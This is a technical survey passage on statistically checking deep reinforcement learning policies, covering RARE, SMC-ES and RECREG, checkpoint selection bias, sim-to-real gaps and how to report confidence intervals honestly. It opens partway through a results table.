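| Maze and River, deep Q-learning | Higher | Higher, mostly by more |
| Barto-big, deep Q-learning | No gain | – |
| Maze, dueling network | About equal | Clearly higher |
| Barto-big, actor-critic | Clearly higher | – |
| River, actor-critic | About equal | – |
| MiniGrid, deep Q-learning | Higher | Higher |
| MiniGrid, dueling network | Higher with replay method, slightly lower with start-state method | Higher, especially with replay method |

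When the evaluation stages estimated return instead, the variance of the return across start cells fell by up to about 40% with deep Q-learning. The average return rose slightly, so the variance didn't fall merely because the good cells got worse. The paper attributes the lack of a gain on Barto-big to the map's simpler structure. The actor-critic policies remained far worse than the others even with evaluation stages, because they learned to reach the goal only from nearby cells.

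The comparison favours evaluation stages in two ways. First, the paper gave every method the same number of training episodes but did not count the evaluation runs. On a map with 600 start cells, the Okamoto bound requires 738 runs per cell for an error of 0.05, or about 4.4 million runs over ten pauses, which is 40 times the number of training episodes. An evaluation run takes less computation than a training episode because the network doesn't learn from it, and a simulator that stops early needs fewer runs. Still, the results show only that evaluation stages make better use of training episodes, not that they make better use of computing time. Second, the paper reports the best of several trainings for each method, which favours methods whose results vary a lot.

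### RARE: restoring states and estimating regret

Evaluation stages need many different start states, so they can't directly help with a task that always begins in the same place. They also give the most practice to the regions with the lowest goal probability, even where no policy could do better.

The 2024 method RARE (regret and state restoration in evaluation-based deep reinforcement learning) addresses both. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how it saves states that the policy visits and later starts new episodes from them. It prioritizes states that appear unfamiliar to the network, or where the network's value estimates for consecutive states are inconsistent. At each pause, it reduces this archive to a fixed size, between 127 and 292 states on the Racetrack maps, keeping states that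 differ from each other. It then applies DSMC to each saved state and each original start state.

RARE weights a state $s$ by its *regret*, the gap between the best achievable result and the current one. This is the same gap that the exhaustive checker computed in the stress test on Barto-big. RARE has no exhaustive checker, so it estimates the gap as

$$\hat R(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E(s) ,$$

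where $E(s)$ is the current estimate and $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is the best result from any similar state at an earlier pause. If there is no earlier result, $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is 1.

Suppose the car reaches the goal with probability 0.28 from a narrow alley, where the best possible probability is 0.30, and with probability 0.60 from an open stretch, where the best possible is 0.90. Evaluation stages would give the alley more weight (0.92 against 0.60). RARE, with accurate regrets and the same constant of 0.2, would give the open stretch more weight (0.50 against 0.22).

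The estimated regret can be too high or far too low. $E_{\text{best}}$ is the highest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high if the policy is already nearly optimal. But if the policy reaches the goal from some state with probability 0.1 and hasn't improved by the next pause, the estimated regret falls to about zero, even if a better policy could reach the goal with probability 0.9. The constant of 0.2 ensures that the state still gets some practice.

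RARE also balances the original start states against the archive. It multiplies the weight of each archived state by $\psi$ and that of each original start by $1-\psi$, where $\psi$ is the average result from the original starts, kept between 0.2 and 0.8. The network therefore practises more from the archive as it gets better at the actual task. (The start probabilities in the paper's formula don't add up to 1, so anyone who implements it has to rescale them.)

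Gros and colleagues compared RARE with deep Q-learning and with Go-Explore, an earlier method that also restarts from saved states but chooses those it has visited least. On one Racetrack map, the probability of reaching the goal was 0.50 with deep Q-learning, 0.65 with Go-Explore and 0.74 with RARE. In the main comparison, which used three maps, RARE did best on the two harder ones and about as well as the other methods on River. In a MiniGrid task with a door and moving obstacles, deep Q-learning never found the goal, while Go-Explore did and RARE did better still.

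These averages include only the trainings in which the policy reached the goal at all. If four trainings end with a goal probability of 0.74 and a fifth never reaches the goal, the average reported this way is 0.74, while the average over all five is 0.59. The average over all five is more relevant to a developer who can run only one training.

To test the two ideas separately, the researchers built a map with a narrow alley in which even a good policy often crashes. Go-Explore never learned to drive out of the alley. RARE without regret learned to, but it practiced there too much. Adding the regret estimate clearly raised the return and the goal probability. This result supports the reasoning behind using regret, though the researchers designed the map to show the effect.

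### RARE in continuous environments

Scherer combined RARE with two widely used training algorithms for continuous control, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). Two simulated robots had to drive around a circle between walls or reach a series of goals, always starting from the same point. RARE often raised the average survival probability or made results more consistent, mainly on the circle task with its original rewards. The size of the benefit depended on the robot, the difficulty of the task and the rewards.

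The evidence is limited. Scherer trained five networks per method for the circle task but only one for the goal task, so a difference between methods in the goal task could be luck. The archive also sorted states by the robot's position alone. In the goal task, obstacles move to new random places in each episode, so two states with the robot in the same position can be very different situations. The checks during training also estimated return rather than the chance of survival, so RARE was not directly training on the situations where survival was least likely.

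### Why training curves mislead

Scherer saved the weights every 50,000 steps and evaluated the copy with the highest training reward, which is a common way to choose a policy. In the PyDSMC paper, Gros and colleagues tested how well training rewards reflect a policy's actual performance. They trained networks on Racetrack, Half Cheetah and a version of MiniGrid. After every learning step, they did separate evaluation runs without exploration and used these runs only for measurement.

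The training curve mostly lay outside the 95% interval from the evaluation runs. It also peaked at a different time, and the policy at its peak was substantially worse than the best one from the same training run. Neither averaging the curves of ten training runs nor showing their range from lowest to highest solved the problem.

Two of the three causes the paper gives are exploration, since the curve includes episodes with deliberately random actions, and the small number of episodes behind each point. If the curve shows the success rate over the last 100 episodes, its 95% error is about ±0.1 for a success rate near 0.5.

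The third cause is that the weights change while the episodes accumulate. Suppose the curve averages the last 1,000 episodes, during which the goal probability rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. The curve shows 0.7, although the current network achieves 0.9. If the next update damages the network and the goal probability drops to 0.6, the curve keeps rising for 250 episodes, because new episodes at 0.6 replace old ones between 0.5 and 0.6. The curve therefore peaks after the damage, and a developer who saves the network at that point gets the damaged version.

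Gros and colleagues had to look for cases in which the curve was accurate or its peak was a good place to stop, and they found a few. They may have somewhat exaggerated the gap between the chosen policy and the best one, because they identified the best policy by taking the highest of many estimates. They acknowledge that evaluating after every learning step may take too much computation in practice. Evaluating at regular intervals is a way to find a good checkpoint with less computation.

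### The inflated score of the best checkpoint

Choosing a checkpoint from separate evaluation runs is better than choosing it from the training curve, but the chosen checkpoint's estimated goal probability will usually be too high. If a developer saves 50 checkpoints, runs each 200 times, and all 50 have a true goal probability of 0.90, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The highest will typically be about 0.945, or 189 successes. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that result is 0.904 to 0.972, which excludes the true value.

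If the runs are independent, the winner's interval has a 57% chance of lying entirely above 0.90, compared with less than 2% for a checkpoint chosen in advance.

The remedy is to freeze the best-scoring checkpoint and compute its interval from fresh runs alone, as for the weakest start state on a map. With 9,701 fresh runs for an error bound of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 19,700 runs. Running every checkpoint 9,701 times would take 485,000 runs, and the best-scoring checkpoint would still typically score about 0.907.

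If fresh runs are impossible, the developer can correct for 50 checks and report a 99.9% interval for the winner, here about 0.87 to 0.98. If the fresh result is disappointing and the developer then tries the runner-up, the developer has made another selection and has to split $\delta$ between the two final checks.

### What one checkpoint's guarantee means for the next

A confidence interval for one checkpoint implies nothing about the next without further assumptions. If a deep Q-learning network estimates the returns of two actions in some state at 50.01 and 50.00, a tiny update can reverse their order and change the policy's choice. If every run passes through that state and the new action leads into a wall, that one update can reduce the goal probability from nearly 1 to 0.

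This also applies to evaluation stages. On Racetrack, the last pause comes after 100,000 episodes but training continues to 110,000, so the finished network has changed since its last check.

The developer can usefully compare the two networks if they can show that the networks rarely disagree. Suppose both policies are deterministic, and a run of the old policy has probability at most $q$ of reaching a state where the new one would act differently. The two policies behave identically until a run reaches such a state, so their goal probabilities differ by at most $q$.

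The developer can estimate $q$ without new simulations by passing the states from recorded runs of the old policy through the new network. If at least one action differs in 30 of 10,000 runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit for $q$ is about 0.004. The recorded runs must not have influenced the training of the new network. After thousands of further training episodes, the networks' actions will probably differ at least once in most runs, and the developer will then need a new check.

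### SMC-ES: searching until a policy passes

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, make a statistical test the stopping condition for training. Their algorithm works on a set of *scenarios*, each of which fixes the start state and all random disturbances of a run:

1. Search for network weights that break no safety rule in any scenario of the set and make the lowest return as high as possible. Call that lowest return $r$.
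2. Freeze the policy and test it on new random scenarios. A run fails if it breaks a safety rule or its return is below $r$, apart from a small tolerance.
3. If no run fails, stop and return the policy with a certificate.
4. Otherwise, add the failed scenarios to the set and return to step 1.

The search uses an *evolution strategy*, which tries random changes to the weights and then moves them in the direction of the changes that worked best. The certificate gives 99% confidence that a random scenario leads to a failure with probability at most 1%. It applies to scenarios from the same simulator and distribution, up to the same time limit.

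A single test needs 459 runs without a failure for this guarantee. But the algorithm may test many policies before one passes, and the paper describes no correction for this. With 459 runs per test, the chance of certifying a policy that fails in more than 1% of scenarios could rise to about 10% over ten tests.

Curcio and colleagues report, however, that certification took well over 1,000 consecutive successful runs. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios completes 1,000 runs without a failure with probability $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. The algorithm could make more than 200 tests of that length before the total error exceeded 1%. If every test was that long, the extra length makes up for the missing correction.

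The method performed well on simulated walking robots. For Humanoid, it certified a minimum return of 12,240, higher than the best average return among the compared methods, 11,888. For Ant, it certified 6,505, compared with a best average of 10,133. A minimum that holds in 99% of scenarios is a stricter measure than an average, so the Humanoid result is impressive. The paper claims that the robot "never falls regardless of its initial state", but the certificate allows falls in up to 1% of scenarios.

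Curcio and colleagues gave the same kind of safety test to 25 published policies for four robots, and 19 failed. They conclude that such policies generally offer no safety guarantees. But one failed run is enough to fail the test, and a policy that fails in only 0.1% of runs has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs. Finding out how unsafe the 19 policies are would require estimating their failure probabilities.

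The guarantee requires much more computation than the compared methods. Training on Humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, which Curcio and colleagues estimate would take about 10,900 hours on one. Those methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

### RECREG: checking each action before taking it

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses sampling to control individual actions while the agent is learning. The method trains a *task policy* to earn reward and a *backup policy* to avoid unsafe events. Before each step, it estimates the probability of an unsafe event if the agent takes the task policy's action and follows the backup policy from then on. If this probability is below a threshold $\epsilon_t$, the agent takes the task policy's action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

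The thresholds for all steps add up to at most $\epsilon$, the total risk the user accepts. If the backup policy keeps the risk below $\epsilon$ from every start state and the method estimates each risk correctly, the probability of an unsafe event is at most $\epsilon$, no matter how bad the task policy is.

The difficulty is estimating the risk. If the transition probabilities are known, the method can compute it exactly, and the guarantee holds from the first episode. If not, it can estimate the transition probabilities from past experience and then simulate possible futures in this learned model. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a guarantee for this version under two further assumptions:

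- There is a known number of steps $H$ within which any excessive risk becomes visible. A car that is going too fast to stop, for example, will hit the obstacle within a few steps.
- The learned transition probabilities are close to the true ones for every state and action.

Their sufficient condition for the second assumption is that the agent has tried every action in every state on the order of

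$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^{2} |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\epsilon'$ is a tolerance smaller than $\epsilon_t$. With $H = 10$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and 100 states, the part before the logarithm is already 100 million. An agent will rarely meet this condition, so the proof does not cover most of its training.

Checking each decision also takes many simulations. If the user accepts a total risk of 0.05 over 100 steps and divides it equally, each action may add at most 0.0005. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 simulated futures without an unsafe event. Being 95% confident about all 100 decisions at once takes about 15,200 per decision. Goodall and Belardinelli describe equal division as too conservative and suggest updating the remaining risk budget after each step.

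In small environments such as grid worlds, with ten training runs each, RECREG met the required safety level in almost all cases. The exceptions were mainly in the larger of these environments. A deep learning version simulates futures with a neural network trained to predict the environment. In the submarine game Seaquest, this version earned higher returns than the compared methods, with few safety violations. Its guarantee depends on the network's accuracy, which nobody has proved for Seaquest.

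A narrow confidence interval doesn't help if the learned model is wrong. If the model's training data doesn't include a particular kind of crash, the model can simulate a million futures without one. The ordinary check avoids this problem because it runs the policy in the environment the claim is about. Once training ends, the developer can freeze the two policies, the learned model, and the switching rule, and apply DSMC to them as a single policy in the original simulator. Errors in the learned model may then make this combined policy crash more often, but they don't invalidate the interval.

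## Reporting a result and judging one

The final check of a frozen policy produces a count of successful runs and an interval. Most people who rely on the result will read only a one-sentence summary, and "the policy is 97% reliable" is a much broader claim than the check supports.

### A complete statement

Here is a full sentence for a Racetrack policy, with invented numbers:

> The car reached the goal within 50 steps without crashing first in 9,410 of 9,701 independent runs of the Barto-big model, version 1.2. Each run started at rest in a start-line cell drawn uniformly at random. The policy used the frozen weights in file B-090 and always took the highest-rated acceleration. The number of runs was fixed in advance, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of success is 0.966 to 0.974.

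The exact limits are 0.9664 and 0.9733. The upper limit is rounded up to 0.974 because rounding it down would make the interval slightly too narrow. A checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) identifies the policy more reliably than a file name, because somebody may later save different weights under the same name. A second sentence should give the outcomes of the other 291 runs, for example 262 crashes and 29 cars still driving after 50 steps.

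Leaving out any part of the sentence invites a particular mistake:

| Part left out | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Weights file | The result also holds for a later checkpoint of the same network. |
| Rule for choosing actions | It also holds with exploration switched on. |
| Model version | It also holds on a more slippery road or with a different collision rule. |
| Start distribution | The car succeeds this often from every cell and at any speed. |
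| Property ("97% success") | 97% is the share of runs without a crash, which would count a parked car as a success. |
| Step limit | 97% is the chance of success with unlimited time. |
| Number of runs | The percentage comes from a large test. (97 successes in 100 runs give the same figure, with an interval of 0.914 to 0.994.) |
| Method and stopping rule | The procedure misses the true value in at most 5% of checks, although an unsound formula or repeated looks can raise that share. |
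| Interval | The policy meets a requirement of 97%, although its true success probability could be 96.6%. |
| Confidence level | The limits are certain. (An equally narrow interval at 50% confidence takes only about an eighth of the runs.) |

A results table rarely has room for all the details of a check. The table in the PyDSMC paper by Gros and colleagues lists the property, method, mean and interval, but the confidence level and start states are in the text. PyDSMC saves each check's settings, number of runs and running time to files that an analyst can publish with the result.

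### How much a wrong simulator can matter

Even a fully stated result applies only to the model. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) explicitly assume that the simulator exactly represents the random dynamics the robot meets in use. Exhaustive checking needs the same assumption because it solves equations containing the same transition probabilities.

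If the simulator is slightly wrong, the analyst can bound the effect. Suppose that for every state, action and set of next states, the simulated and real probabilities of moving into that set differ by at most $\eta$. On Racetrack, $\eta$ is 0.001 if accelerations fail with probability 0.2 in the simulator and 0.201 in reality.

Now imagine a simulated car and a real car that start in the same state and share their random outcomes as far as possible. While they are in the same state, the policy chooses the same action for both, and they can move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\eta$. They are therefore still together after $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\eta)^H$, and in that case the property has the same result for both. If $p$ is the simulated probability of the property and $p^*$ the real one,

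$$|p - p^*| \;\le\; 1-(1-\eta)^H \;\le\; H\eta .$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $H = 50$, the probability can shift by up to 0.05, which is five times an error bound of 0.01. The interval of 0.966 to 0.974 for the simulated car becomes 0.916 to 1 for the real one. Even a billion runs would only raise the lower limit to about 0.92.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the bound $1-(1-\eta)^H$ in a more general setting and shows that it is tight. For example, suppose a real car's steering fails with probability 0.001 at each step, any failure causes a crash, and the simulator omits these failures. A policy that never crashes in simulation then crashes the real car within 50 steps with probability 0.049.

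Most errors shift the result by less than the bound allows. If the wheels slip with probability 0.201 instead of 0.2 at the icy bend, the first driver's crash probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0202. The bound for two slippery stretches allows a shift of 0.002, ten times as much. When the analyst knows which parameter is uncertain, repeating the check with several values of it is usually more informative than the bound. But repeating the check cannot reveal the effect of something missing from the model, such as the steering fault.

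The bound also approaches 1 as runs get longer. With $\eta = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, it is 0.63. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that replaces $H$ with the expected number of steps until the run is decided. If that takes 20 steps on average, the shift is at most 0.02, whatever the step limit. For properties without a step limit, this version requires the simulator and reality to agree on which states can no longer reach the goal. For example, a circling car might never leave its circle in the simulator, while a real one has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding onto the goal line at each step. The probability of eventually reaching the goal is then 0 in the simulator and 1 in reality.

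Determining $\eta$ is the harder problem. Measuring a slip probability near 0.2 to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 615,000 real accelerations, even if the probability is the same everywhere on the track. Few developers have that much data, so the simulator's error is often larger than the sampling error, and nobody knows its size.

### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

Researchers have measured the gap between simulated and real results for robot arms by running the same policies in a simulator and on hardware. Many of these policies were trained on human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but simulator errors can lead an analyst to misjudge either kind.

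Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested five systems on 45 arrangements of household objects. Four were neural policies trained only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model that wrote control programs and left the grasping to one of the four, Galaxea 0.5. The success rates were:

| System | Simulation | Real robot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
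| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

With 9,701 simulated runs, an analyst could have estimated GR00T's simulated success rate to within one percentage point, but the estimate would still have been about 30 points away from the real success rate. The gap arose partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones.

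A simulated success rate isn't always an upper bound on the real one, although Hickok recommends reading it that way. *SimFoundry* (2026) compares two simulators with a real robot. One policy stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. An analyst therefore can't assume that a simulator is optimistic without testing it.

Simulators have been better at ranking policies than at predicting their success rates. The order in Hickok's table is the same in both columns, though with five systems and 45 trials each, that could partly be luck. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulated and real success rates differed by 31 points on average, yet the policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the real success rates were close, 40% and 35%, but the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%. *Success Rates Are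 Not Model Properties* (2026) found weaker agreement for five checkpoints, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.60, which means two of the ten pairs were in the wrong order if there were no ties. A simulated comparison is therefore reasonable evidence about which policy is better, but the interval around a simulated success rate gives little information about the real rate until somebody has measured the gap between them.

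### Adjusting the interval

In the simplest case, the analyst can show that the probability of any set of complete runs differs between simulation and reality by at most $\Delta$. Widening the interval by $\Delta$ on each side then makes it valid for the real system at the same confidence. The bound $H\eta$ is one way to obtain $\Delta$. This adjustment is too crude for rare failures, because with $\Delta = 0.05$ even a simulated crash probability of zero allows a real one of up to 5%.

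Other methods measure the shift differently. Vincent and colleagues bound the failure probability, average cost and worst outcomes, and their bounds hold under a specified amount of shift. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) predicts, during a run, whether the run will satisfy its specification. It allows for a shift measured by an *f-divergence*, one of a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their computations are tractable for linear systems, but most simulated robots are nonlinear. Each guarantee holds only if the real shift is within the stated limit, which simulated runs alone can't confirm.

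Real trials can. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy $m$ times on the real robot and repeat each trial in simulation under matching conditions. With real results $Y_i$, matching simulated results $Z_i$ and $N$ further simulated results $Z'_j$, the basic estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Z'_j \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(Y_i - Z_i) .$$

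The second term corrects the simulator's average error. Suppose a policy succeeds in 97% of 9,701 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, nine succeed only in simulation and one succeeds only in reality. The correction is −0.08, so the estimated real success rate is 0.89. The 95% margin of error, using the normal approximation, is about ±0.060. If 88 of the 100 real trials succeeded, using them alone would give ±0.064, so the simulated runs add very little precision.

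The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. In one experiment by Badithela and colleagues, with 60 paired tests and up to 700 further simulations, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. The 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160, which reduced the number of real trials needed for that precision by over 25%. In another, the correlation was about zero, and the simulations didn't narrow the interval. Their method is valid in both cases if the analyst draws the test conditions at random from those the claim covers.

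### Changes after the check

An accurate result can stop applying if conditions change. If cars start in different places, the analyst can sometimes reuse the old runs. Suppose the start line has ten cells and the failure probability, averaged over all ten, is at most 0.034. If every car now starts in the same cell, the failure probability could be as high as 0.34, since all the failures might come from that cell. The old runs provide no guarantee for starts that the check never included. Hickok cites studies of the simulated benchmark LIBERO in which policies' success rates fell from above 90% to below 30%, some of them to zero, after modest changes to the tasks.

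Retraining creates a new policy, which needs its own check unless the developer can show that it rarely acts differently from the old one.

Other agents may also change their behaviour in response to the policy. Suppose that another driver cuts in front of the car in 1% of simulated runs, and one in ten of these incidents ends in a crash, contributing 0.001 to the crash probability. If real drivers learn that the car always brakes for them and begin to cut in on 30% of trips, the contribution rises to 0.03, although the network and the road are the same. No number of simulated runs could have revealed this increase, because the simulated drivers had fixed habits.

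An adversary who can choose the start state is a more extreme case. If the car always crashes from one start state in 100,000 and never from the others, random starts give a crash probability of 0.00001. An adversary who finds that state and can put the car there causes a crash every time. An average over random runs therefore doesn't bound the worst case, however narrow its confidence interval. The aircraft-taxiing network from the section on rare failures had the same weakness.

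An analyst can simulate a particular attacker and get a valid interval for it, but a cleverer attacker may do better. Mazouni and colleagues describe a 2018 method that searches for dangerous environments by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict where the policy comes closest to breaking a safety rule. Such a search can prove that an attack exists, but showing that none exists requires a method that covers every choice the attacker could make, such as exhaustive checking with those choices left open.

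### Whether the result counts as verification

Gros and colleagues use the word "verification" freely for statistical checks of neural policies. The argument for this usage is that the analyst checks a precisely defined property and can prove a limit on how often the procedure gives a wrong interval, while ordinary testing provides neither. The limit can also be very strict, since with the Okamoto bound, reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million takes only about four times as many runs. This argument applies only to sound methods.

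Critics object that a chance of error remains and that nobody has tested the model. Badithela and colleagues write that the gap between simulation and reality "precludes rigorous statistical inferences" about real performance from simulation alone. This is a strong argument against claims about real robots, but it applies equally to an exhaustive check of the same model, which almost everyone calls verification.

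The more important difference is what the two methods can show. Mazouni and colleagues classify statistical model checking as formal verification, but say that formal verification aims to prove a policy safe and results in either a confirmation or a counterexample. Even a billion runs without a crash can't prove that a policy never crashes. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make this distinction between exhaustive verification of all behaviours and statistical verification of all but a small fraction.

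Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained controllers for a cart balancing a pole and for a four-rotor drone, and gradually enlarged the region of start states in which each controller passed a statistical test. The final regions were about 6 and 224 times as large as regions certified mathematically. These ratios compare two different guarantees. The mathematical method guarantees safety throughout its region if its modelling assumptions hold, while the statistical test permits a small share of scenarios to fail, so part of the larger region may be unsafe. The controllers also outperformed the alternatives on physical hardware, which is separate evidence that a simulated check can't provide.

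The word "certified" is even riskier. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) take certification to mean a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. They found that no certification method for machine-learning systems met this definition at the time. A developer's own statistical test doesn't meet it either, even if its output is called a certificate.

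"Statistically verified" is a fair description of a policy if the probability and the model are stated immediately afterward, as in "statistically verified at 95% confidence to reach the goal with probability at least 0.966 in model version 1.2". "Verified safe" is not a fair description because it omits the failures that the check allows.

### Questions for judging a report

1. Do about 1,000 new runs with the published weights give roughly the published result? If not, the analyst may have checked a different policy or connected the network wrongly.
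2. Do the successes, crashes and undecided runs add up to the total? A mismatch can reveal discarded runs.
3. Does a Clopper–Pearson interval computed from the counts match the published one? A much narrower published interval suggests an unsound formula or a wrong confidence setting.
4. When did the analyst decide on the number of runs? This detects stopping at a favourable moment.
5. How many checkpoints, start states and properties did the analyst try? This detects a best result presented as if it were the only one.
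6. Do the start states match those in actual use? This detects a success rate raised by easy starts.
7. How large is the simulator's error per step, multiplied by the average length of a run? If the product exceeds the interval's half-width, the result is less precise than it looks.
8. Have the weights, the environment or the behaviour of other agents changed since the check? This detects an outdated result.
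9. Does the conclusion contain "safe", "never" or "worst case"? These words often mean that somebody has mistaken an average for a guarantee about every run.
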